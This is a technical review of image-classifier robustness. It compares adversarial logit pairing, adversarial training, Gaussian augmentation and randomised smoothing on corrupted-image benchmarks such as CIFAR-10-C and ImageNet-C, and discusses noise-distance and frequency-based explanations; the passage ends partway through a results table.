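Compared with ordinary training, ALP does best on noise in both tests, followed by blur, digital corruptions and then weather. The results differ on whether ALP helps overall. In the CIFAR-100 test, it helps only on noise.

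Several differences could explain why ALP did so much worse on CIFAR-100. Sun and colleagues' figures here cover only the highest severity, which favours ALP. One-step FGSM is also a weaker training attack than PGD. Chun and colleagues also used a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the network's parameters) for adversarial training than for ordinary training, so ALP may not account for all of the difference between their two networks.

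They also covered the middle of each image with a black square half as wide as the image. ALP's error on these images was 92.3%, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary network. The square changes the pixels it covers far more than any perturbation that ALP trains on.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images is simpler than ALP and did better on corruptions. It lowered the mean error on corrupted images to 42.0% and raised the clean error only to 19.5%. Almost all of the gain came from the noise group, where the error fell to 54.6%. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so this part of the comparison favours Gaussian augmentation. On blur and weather, the network trained with noise did slightly worse than the ordinary network, but still better than the ALP network.

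### Is it the pairing or the adversarial training?

Neither Hendrycks and Dietterich nor Sun and colleagues tested a network trained on attacked images without the pairing penalty, so their results can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of training on attacked images.

Chun and colleagues also tested adversarial training without pairing, which gave an error of 26.9% on clean images and a mean error of 51.9% on corrupted ones, each about two points higher than with ALP. Corruption raised the error by almost the same amount in both cases, 25.0 points without pairing and 25.3 with it. At least in this test, pairing made the network slightly more accurate overall but did not reduce the error that corruption added.

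The failure on fog and contrast also occurs without pairing. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that standard adversarial training gave an accuracy of 79.5% on CIFAR images corrupted with Gaussian noise, 60.2% with fog and 43.3% with contrast changes. TRADES and MART, two later versions of adversarial training, had almost the same pattern, and all five methods compared did worst on contrast and second worst on fog. Rusak and colleagues note that other researchers have linked such patterns to whether a corruption alters fine detail or broad areas of light and dark.

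Networks without adversarial training can also fail on contrast. Sun and colleagues' main ResNet-26 used group normalisation, but they also trained a version with batch normalisation. At severity 5, the batch normalisation version had an error of 69.2% on contrast, not far below ALP's 73.6%. Its mean error over the 15 corruptions was 46.5%, compared with 34.6% for the group normalisation version. Changing the normalisation made a difference of about 12 points, more than twice the average effect of ALP at the same severity.

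### What single networks can show

None of these studies reports how much results vary across repeated training runs, and each may describe only one ALP network. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so random variation in which images were chosen should shift an error rate by only about one point. The changes of 28 points on Gaussian noise and 37 on fog are far larger, and training runs would have to vary enormously to produce them by chance. But the 0.2-point gap between the means at severity 3 is too small to count as a difference.

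It is harder to judge how far the results apply to other ALP networks, because the training recipes also differ. If Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the released network, it had been trained on clean images with the pairing penalty, but without a classification loss on the attacked copies. Chun and colleagues included that loss but used a one-step attack. An improvement in stability under one recipe therefore cannot be compared directly with a loss of accuracy under another.

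Image size also limits this evidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their paper, that results on corrupted 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. They later released such a dataset anyway, CIFAR-10-C. Both accuracy tests of ALP used 32-by-32 images, and the stability test used 64-by-64 images.

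ALP still appears in newer comparisons such as *PRBench* (2025), which tests it alongside TRADES and MART for "probabilistic robustness", meaning robustness to random perturbations instead of the worst one. Small random perturbations are closer to the mild noise in ImageNet-P than to fog or low contrast, so these scores cannot show how well ALP handles weather. A more direct test would compare the accuracy of the released ALP network on Tiny ImageNet-C with that of an ordinary network with the same pre-training. None of the three studies of ALP under common corruptions and perturbations reported that comparison.

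## First view: both failures come from the same nearby errors

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are closely related. On their view, a network that misclassifies even a small share of noisy images should be expected to have errors very close to the original images, and an attack finds those errors. The ALP results might suggest otherwise, since ALP made predictions steadier under noise but attackers could still fool the network.

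This view starts from a classifier's error set, $E$, which contains every image it mislabels. Random noise shows how much of the space around an image belongs to $E$, and an attack shows how far the image is from the nearest point of $E$. If that amount largely determines that distance, adversarial perturbations need no separate explanation.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary of the error set is flat and lies at distance $d$ from a clean image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ however many pixels there are. The error rate under noise, $\mu$, is therefore

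$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away in $\ell_2$ distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. Adversarial perturbations are surprisingly close because images have so many dimensions, not because the boundary has an odd shape.

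Moving the errors farther away is also hard. Doubling their distance to 0.47 requires the error rate under the same noise to fall from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million.

### From a flat boundary to any error set

Real networks do not have flat boundaries. To deal with other shapes, Ford and colleagues used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The ordinary isoperimetric inequality concerns fences: among all fields of a given area, a circular one needs the shortest fence. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces area. Take all error sets that noisy images hit with the same probability $\mu$, and extend each by a margin $\varepsilon$ on every side. The set that gains the least probability is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For noisy copies $x$ of a single image, this gives

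$$\mathbb{P}\left[d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\right] \;\ge\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is below one half, the right-hand side reaches one half at $\varepsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression as before. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever shape the error set has, and a flat boundary is the best case for the defender.

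The theorem is about noisy images, though, and an attacker usually starts from a clean one. A classifier could correctly label everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and mislabel everything beyond that. It would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, and typical noisy copies would lie within about 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image would be 5.71 away from the nearest error. Experiments on real networks are therefore needed to show whether clean images are also close to errors.

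### How closely real networks follow the prediction

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the decision boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation, and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and Gaussian augmentation. For most images, the measured distance was close to the predicted one. The adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

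The formula fit single images less well. At $\sigma = 0.08$, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of about 0.25, and PGD found one at 0.19. However, an untargeted attack found an error of another class at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error. For a CIFAR-10 image with a 0.21% chance of being classified as "frog" at $\sigma = 0.04$, the formula gives 0.11 (the paper prints 0.081), and PGD found an error at 0.159.

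In a second experiment, Ford and colleagues tested the isoperimetric bound directly. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the median was close to the maximum the bound allows. A network at that maximum can move its errors farther from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise, and they attributed most of the adversarially trained network's gain to this drop in errors. But PGD can miss the nearest error, so the networks may be farther from the maximum than they appear.

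Reducing errors in noise is also hard. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images with added noise ($\sigma = 0.15$) classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. If a network misclassifies 22.5% of an image's noisy copies at that noise level, half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.11 of an error.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reach a similar conclusion from geometry, without using noise. They sampled images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a class. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in roughly 20. A region that fills almost all of image space passes close to every image, so a picture of a dog is never far from the "cat" region. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions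 had higher accuracy under attack. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that attacks are easy because error regions are large, not because networks have rare weak spots.

### What each kind of training did for the other test

If the two failures share a cause, training against one should help with the other. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities, for Ford and colleagues' networks. The Gaussian augmentation used noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.1.

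| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Frosted glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | 77.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
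| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Mean of 15, without Gaussian noise | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise by more than 23 points, although it used only perturbations computed by an attack. Gaussian augmentation also improved accuracy under small attacks, but by less than adversarial training did. Both results support the view that the two failures share a cause.

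At the highest severity of fog and contrast, adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both reduced accuracy. Accuracy on contrast fell from 85.7% with ordinary training to 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with Gaussian augmentation. On fog, it fell from 76.6% to 44.2% and 38.0%, respectively. ALP also reduces accuracy on both corruptions.

On ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation raised an InceptionV3's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered its accuracy under fog and contrast changes by about six points each. When Ford and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG images, instead of adding the noise themselves, accuracy under noise rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. The network had learned to handle one precise kind of noise, and compression alone, which a person can barely see, lowered its accuracy from 57% to 10% at the highest noise severity.

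### Noise accuracy as a check on a defence

Gradient masking works by misleading an attacker's search, but a test with random noise involves no search. Ford and colleagues therefore proposed using noise to check defences. If a defence has moved errors farther from the inputs, accuracy in noise should improve too. If only accuracy under PGD improves, the more likely explanation is that PGD is failing to find the errors.

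They tried the check on several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already bypassed, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the check would have exposed them all. The check also takes little computation, whereas finding the exact distance to the nearest error is intractable in general. In the conference version of the paper, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) proposed error in noise as a tractable measure for evaluating defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a similar test, with steadily increasing noise, for defences meant to improve general robustness, and adds random rotations and shifts.

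This check would not have raised suspicion about ALP. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an ALP network's predictions were steadier under noise, and the ALP network of Sun and colleagues more than halved the error on severe Gaussian noise. Yet attacks by Engstrom and colleagues cut one released ALP network's accuracy to 0.6%, and attacks by Mosbach and colleagues cut another's to 3.6%. This evidence is imperfect, because it comes from several networks and Hendrycks and Dietterich measured stability instead of accuracy. But better behaviour in noise clearly did not mean that ALP's reported accuracy under attack was reliable.

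The distance formula explains how both findings can hold. A defence can greatly reduce a network's errors in noise and still leave it defenceless at the budgets attackers use. Suppose a defence halves the error rate on 64-by-64 images from 20% to 10%, under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. If the boundary is flat, the distance to the nearest error grows from 0.084 to 0.128. If the boundary also depends equally on all 12,288 values, an attacker can cover that distance by changing each value by about 0.0012, less than a third of one level out of 255. The attacks on ALP had a budget of 16 levels. To withstand that budget, the same flat-boundary classifier would need an error rate in noise below one in $10^{1000}$.

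Checking accuracy in noise is even less informative for a defence that trains on noise. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which gave no real robustness, both trained with Gaussian noise, so good accuracy in noise would show only that they had learned their training task. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against training on the same image changes used for testing.

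False alarms are also possible. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With "pepper" noise, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The PGD-trained network appears to have learned to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold, which removes small changes to pixels that start near black or white, but not large random changes. The network's response is far from linear, so the flat-boundary argument does not apply.

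Other quick tests for masking have similar limits. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to the practice of treating five common signs of masking as a sufficient test. Researchers have good reason to attack a defence harder when it fails a noise check, but a pass does not justify ending the attacks.

### Turning noise accuracy into a guarantee

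The link also runs the other way: good accuracy in noise can yield a proof of adversarial robustness, provided that the classifier changes how it decides. This is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for Gaussian noise. Take any base classifier $f$, and let the smoothed classifier $g$ return the class that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the image:

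$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\eta)=c\right), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of any other class. No perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the vote. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, it shrinks to 0.21.

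The proof considers the base classifier that would lose votes fastest as the attacker shifts the image. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of length $r$, the winning class still has probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. In the example, the winning class keeps at least 87% of the vote after a shift of 0.3, and its share can't drop to half until the shift reaches 0.58.

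Ford and colleagues used the same expression to limit how far the base network's errors can be from typical noisy images. Here, it gives a distance that an attacker has to exceed to change the vote. The two statements don't conflict, because fooling $f$ on one image doesn't necessarily change the majority among thousands of noisy copies.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which lowers clean accuracy, from 67% for the classifier used at 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0. The radii are small next to the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a uniform change with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5 moves each value by about a third of one intensity level, whereas the RobustBench budget for ImageNet is four levels.

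Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. Prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The base network also has to classify noisy images accurately, and ordinary training doesn't include such images, so they trained it with Gaussian augmentation. The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so it does not show that Gaussian augmentation makes a network robust without the vote.

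### A broader notion of robustness

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) suggest in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that networks make these errors because they use any pattern that predicts the label, and ordinary training doesn't teach them which patterns to ignore. They filtered ImageNet pictures until only the finest detail remained, which is almost invisible to people. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still reached over 50% accuracy. When the filter instead left only blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

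A network that relies on such patterns can fail whenever an attacker, a camera or the weather disturbs them. An attack is then the worst case of a more general problem, in which the test images differ from the training images and patterns that used to predict the label no longer do. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on some fragile patterns and more on others, so it doesn't solve the general problem. This is how a network can gain 23 points on shot noise and lose 30 on severe contrast changes. It is misleading to call such a network "robust" without naming the perturbations it is robust to.

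Gilmer, who worked on both papers, is among the researchers who have concluded that defences need harder and more varied tests than small gradient-based perturbations. Ford and colleagues recommended that designers of defences report accuracy on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, partly because a wide range of corruptions reveals failures that attacks within a norm budget miss. They also argued that an attacker does not need a carefully computed perturbation if random corruption already causes errors.

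This is persuasive as advice on testing, but as a theory of both failures it is less precise than the distance formula, because "relies on fragile patterns" doesn't predict which patterns a given kind of training will remove.

### Fog and blur are not Gaussian noise

The formula and the theorem both assume Gaussian noise. Fog, blur and low contrast move an image in particular directions, and a low error rate in random directions is weak evidence of a low error rate in those directions. Ford and colleagues acknowledged that the relationship was more complicated for corruptions other than Gaussian noise.

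Yin and colleagues explain part of the pattern by frequency. Compared with natural images, Gaussian noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so both adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation push a network to rely on broad areas of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. When they trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, it became more robust to random low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. Fog evidently has a structure that random noise of the same frequencies lacks.

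*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found a similar divide by injecting noise inside a network, shaped to match how its internal signals respond to altered images. Noise modelled on responses to Gaussian noise protected against white-box attacks about as well as noise modelled on responses to attacks. Noise modelled on responses to other natural changes protected less, and robustness to those changes mostly did not transfer. The first view therefore has good support for Gaussian noise and small attacks, but much weaker support for corruption robustness as a whole.

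### A bound on distance is not a promise about training

Even for Gaussian noise, the theorem only sets a maximum distance to the nearest error. Fewer errors in noise raise that maximum, but the remaining errors may stay as close as before. The MNIST network shows that moving errors away from clean images does not guarantee fewer errors in noise either.

In practice, training against attacks often improves robustness to noise as well. *PRBench* reports that, in most cases, adversarial training improved accuracy under random perturbations more than methods designed for them did, but training for random perturbations did not bring comparable accuracy under attack. This asymmetry is unsurprising given the distance formula, because even a large drop in noise errors moves the boundary only a little.

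Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, offer a theoretical connection. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half. If the average loss over noisy copies is 0.07, at most about 10% of them can be misclassified. They lower this average by training on attacked copies, giving less weight to those with the highest loss. However, their full objective equals the average loss under Gaussian noise, which Gaussian augmentation also minimises. Their result explains how attacked images can improve average accuracy, but not why average accuracy should protect against the worst case.

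The best evidence that noise training can protect against attacks comes from an artificial task. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained networks to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program generated and labelled the 60-by-60 images, so they could use 66 million. With ordinary training, a network classified 98.75% of clean images correctly, but only 12.86% under a PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.15. Training with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.08$ raised accuracy under attack to 92.84%. This roughly matches the flat-boundary formula, which implies that an image can withstand a change of 0.15 once its error rate under noise of $\sigma = 0.08$ is below about 3%.

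Natural photographs are harder because, as Kindermans and Staats point out, ImageNet is far smaller and many of its pictures have more than one reasonable label. Image size also matters. When they doubled the width and height of the drawings, and the attack's length to match, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52%. They expected larger images to need still more data, and noise training to eventually stop working as images grew.

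## Second view: the two are separate and can conflict

On the second view, training a network to resist attacks does not generally help it handle common corruptions, and can make it worse. The earlier evidence of a benefit came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C, which has larger images and 1,000 classes, and found that the training made them clearly worse at handling corruptions.

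### Adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C

They tested two networks that other groups had trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The ResNet-50 classified 29.1% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 39.2% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The ResNet-152, which was Xie and colleagues' network with denoising blocks, scored 35.0%, compared with 45.0% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-152. These accuracies are averaged over the five levels of corruption severity.

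| Corruption | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 30.9 |
| Zoom blur | 36.2 | 31.4 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
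| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Mean of all 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Fog and contrast account for about half of each network's overall loss. Excluding these two corruptions, the ResNet-50 still loses about six points on average and the ResNet-152 about five. The ResNet-50 gets worse even on Gaussian noise, the corruption where the first view has the best support.

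However, both networks had also become much less accurate on clean images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, against 75.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell more on clean images (14.7 points) than on corrupted ones (10.1 points). The average loss on ImageNet-C could therefore be a side effect of a generally weaker classifier, but that cannot explain why accuracy on fog fell by 40 points or more. The ResNet-152 had also trained at a budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, and training with much smaller perturbations can affect corruptions differently.

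*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that adversarial training improved adversarial robustness by 25% but worsened clean error by 54% and robustness on ImageNet-C by 23%. These appear to be relative changes. A modified version improved adversarial robustness by 65% but worsened clean error by only 28% and corruption robustness by 14%. Because the modified version had smaller losses on both clean and corrupted images, greater adversarial robustness does not have to mean a larger loss of accuracy under corruption.

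### Handwritten digits

Rusak and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to handwritten digits. They compared three defended networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

| Defence | Clean | Mean of 15 | Brightness | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.1 → 98.5 | 86.9 → 75.6 | 88 → 27 | 50 → 63 |
| Certified defence | 98.8 → 98.2 | 74.3 → 68.6 | 34 → 11 | 23 → 25 |
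| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 99.5 → 99.0 | 89.8 → 87.0 | 95 → 72 | 79 → 64 |

Clean accuracy barely changed here, so it can't explain the losses. The budget still might, since the PGD network of Mądry and colleagues was trained on changes of up to 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white. That network applies a threshold to each pixel, and a brighter background could push black pixels past it, which may be why brightness hurt the network so much. Fog was not a consistent problem on MNIST-C, so the pattern from photographs does not carry over to every dataset.

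### Does training on noise protect against attacks?

In the other direction, Rusak and colleagues found that training on noise slightly improved adversarial robustness. They fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and from 42.3% to 47.1% without the noise corruptions. Under a 200-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 28.1%. An adversarially trained network scored 58.5% under the same attack.

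A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one intensity level, or a sixteenth of the RobustBench budget for ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues ran the test only to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack. The first view's distance formula also predicts a gain this small.

They then tried a hybrid of the two kinds of training. A second network learned to generate the noise distribution that most misled the classifier, while the classifier learned to resist it. The noise was independent from pixel to pixel, so it could not form a pattern tailored to a particular image, as an attack does. This method reached 51.1% on ImageNet-C and 28.6% under the same small attack. Training on a worst case can therefore help with corruptions if the worst case is a type of noise instead of a perturbation computed for each image.

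### Broad patterns and fine detail

Adversarial training improves robustness to some corruptions but greatly reduces accuracy on others, so the two kinds of robustness don't always conflict. Yin and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on the corruption's spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image.

Take a row of four pixels with values 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. It is the sum of three patterns:

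- the average, 0.5 everywhere
- a broad wave, +0.3, +0.3, −0.3, −0.3
- a fine wave, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1

The broad wave has a low frequency and the fine wave has a high one. The Fourier transform splits any image into waves like these, running in every direction. In photographs, the broad waves are usually much stronger than the fine ones. The broad waves carry the bright sky above the dark hill, while the fine ones carry fur, grass and sharp edges.

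Halving the contrast of the row moves each value halfway towards the average, giving 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Both waves shrink by half, but the broad one was larger, so it accounts for most of the change. To measure this, Yin and colleagues computed the share of a corruption's energy at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Here $X$ is the image, $C(X)$ is the corrupted version, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only the higher frequencies. If $H$ keeps only the fine wave, the share for the halved contrast is 10%. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all four dimensions of the row, so its share averages 25%, and it is a high-frequency corruption only relative to the image.

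Fog also acts mainly on the broad patterns. Blur does the opposite, removing fine detail and leaving most of the broad structure.

### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues tested them one at a time:

1. Choose one wave, identified by its horizontal and vertical frequency $(i, j)$, and scale it to an $\ell_2$ length of 1. Call it $U_{i,j}$.
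2. Add it to each test image as $X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$, where $v$ sets the strength and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. Each colour channel gets its own $r$.
3. Record the network's error rate on these images.
4. Colour the cell $(i, j)$ of a grid according to this error rate, then repeat for the next wave.

The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the finished grid. On CIFAR-10, with $v = 4$ and 1,000 images, the ordinary network made many errors everywhere except near the centre. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but shrank the region of low error at the centre. A test with random noise of length 8 confirmed this. The ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but it did far worse than both with high-frequency noise.

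Both results fit the explanation that these kinds of training make a network rely on broad patterns, which fog disturbs.

PGD perturbations against the ordinary network had more high-frequency content than photographs do, but those against the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, much like photographs. Removing fine detail would not protect the ordinary network, because that network makes errors at nearly every frequency. Adding one strong wave of the right frequency, with a norm of 24, cut an ImageNet network's accuracy below 10%, though a person could still recognise the pictures.

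### Filtering as a test of the explanation

If neglecting fine detail causes the trouble with fog, a network that never receives fine detail should have the same trouble, even without adversarial training. Yin and colleagues tested this by filtering the network's input with either a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, or a high-pass filter, which removes the broadest patterns. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

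| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 82.8 | 89.9 | 65.1 |
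| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

The low-pass filter raised accuracy on shot noise by 7 points and lowered it on fog by 8 and on contrast by 13. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 40.3%, while a high-pass filter raised it to 64.6%. The high-pass filter also raised accuracy on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1% but lowered it on noise. These results are the best support for the frequency explanation, because the filters change only the frequencies available to the network.

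Whether adversarial training helped the CIFAR-10 networks also depends on the score. It raised average accuracy under corruption from 77% to 81%, but it raised the mean corruption error, measured relative to the ordinary network, from 100 to 108. The corruption error is a ratio, so an increase in error on brightness from 5.1% to 13.0% counts as 2.6 times the baseline, while the larger drop on shot noise, from 32.3% to 17.3%, counts as about half the baseline.

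### Where frequency is not enough

Gaussian augmentation reduces accuracy on fog and contrast much more in some experiments than in others, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete. In the ImageNet experiment of Yin and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast. But the noise-trained ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues fell only from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on contrast. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network and kept half of each batch clean, whereas Yin and colleagues added noise of varying strength to every image. A network can evidently learn to cope with noise while losing little accuracy on fog.

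Training on fog-like noise made a network worse at handling fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are a special case because photographs hold most of their information there. A network can learn to ignore fine detail and lose little, but it needs the broad patterns to recognise the picture.

The size of a change may matter as well as its frequency. Suppose a loss of contrast leaves a bird only 10 levels brighter than the sky behind it. Training a network against attacks of up to 16 levels discourages it from relying on that difference, because the attacks could erase or reverse it. This would hurt accuracy on low-contrast images even if the network used all frequencies equally.

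The explanation fits blur less well. Blur removes fine detail, so it should have little effect on a network that ignores fine detail, and the low-pass filter improved accuracy on all five kinds of blur in the table. Adversarial training improved accuracy clearly on frosted glass and Gaussian blur, slightly on zoom blur, and not at all on defocus and motion blur. On ImageNet-C, it lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on defocus blur from 38.7% to 21.4%, a larger drop than on clean images, and raised accuracy only on frosted glass. Adversarial training must therefore do something other than filter out fine detail.

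Part of the difference between the two datasets may come from the networks used. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used the gradient of the loss to measure sensitivity to each frequency, and found that it depended on the dataset, training method and architecture. So a pattern found with one network on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about a different network on ImageNet.

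AutoAugment, which trains on a learned mixture of ordinary image edits, prepares a network for corruptions more effectively than adversarial training does. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86%, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits, and it beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation. Its designers tuned it for accuracy on clean images, and it involves no adversarial attacks.

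### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two are independent, which is a stronger claim than that they conflict. They argued that ImageNet-C gives too much weight to noise (three kinds) and blur (four kinds) and leaves out shifts, rotations and occlusions, so they built their own set of ten perturbations. When training on one kind of noise also protected a network against other kinds, they kept only one of them, and they did the same for blur.

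The ResNet-18 networks classified ImageNet images into five broad groups: birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. Each perturbation's score was a network's accuracy on the altered images divided by its accuracy on clean images, so low clean accuracy did not by itself lower the score.

| Perturbation | Ordinary | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
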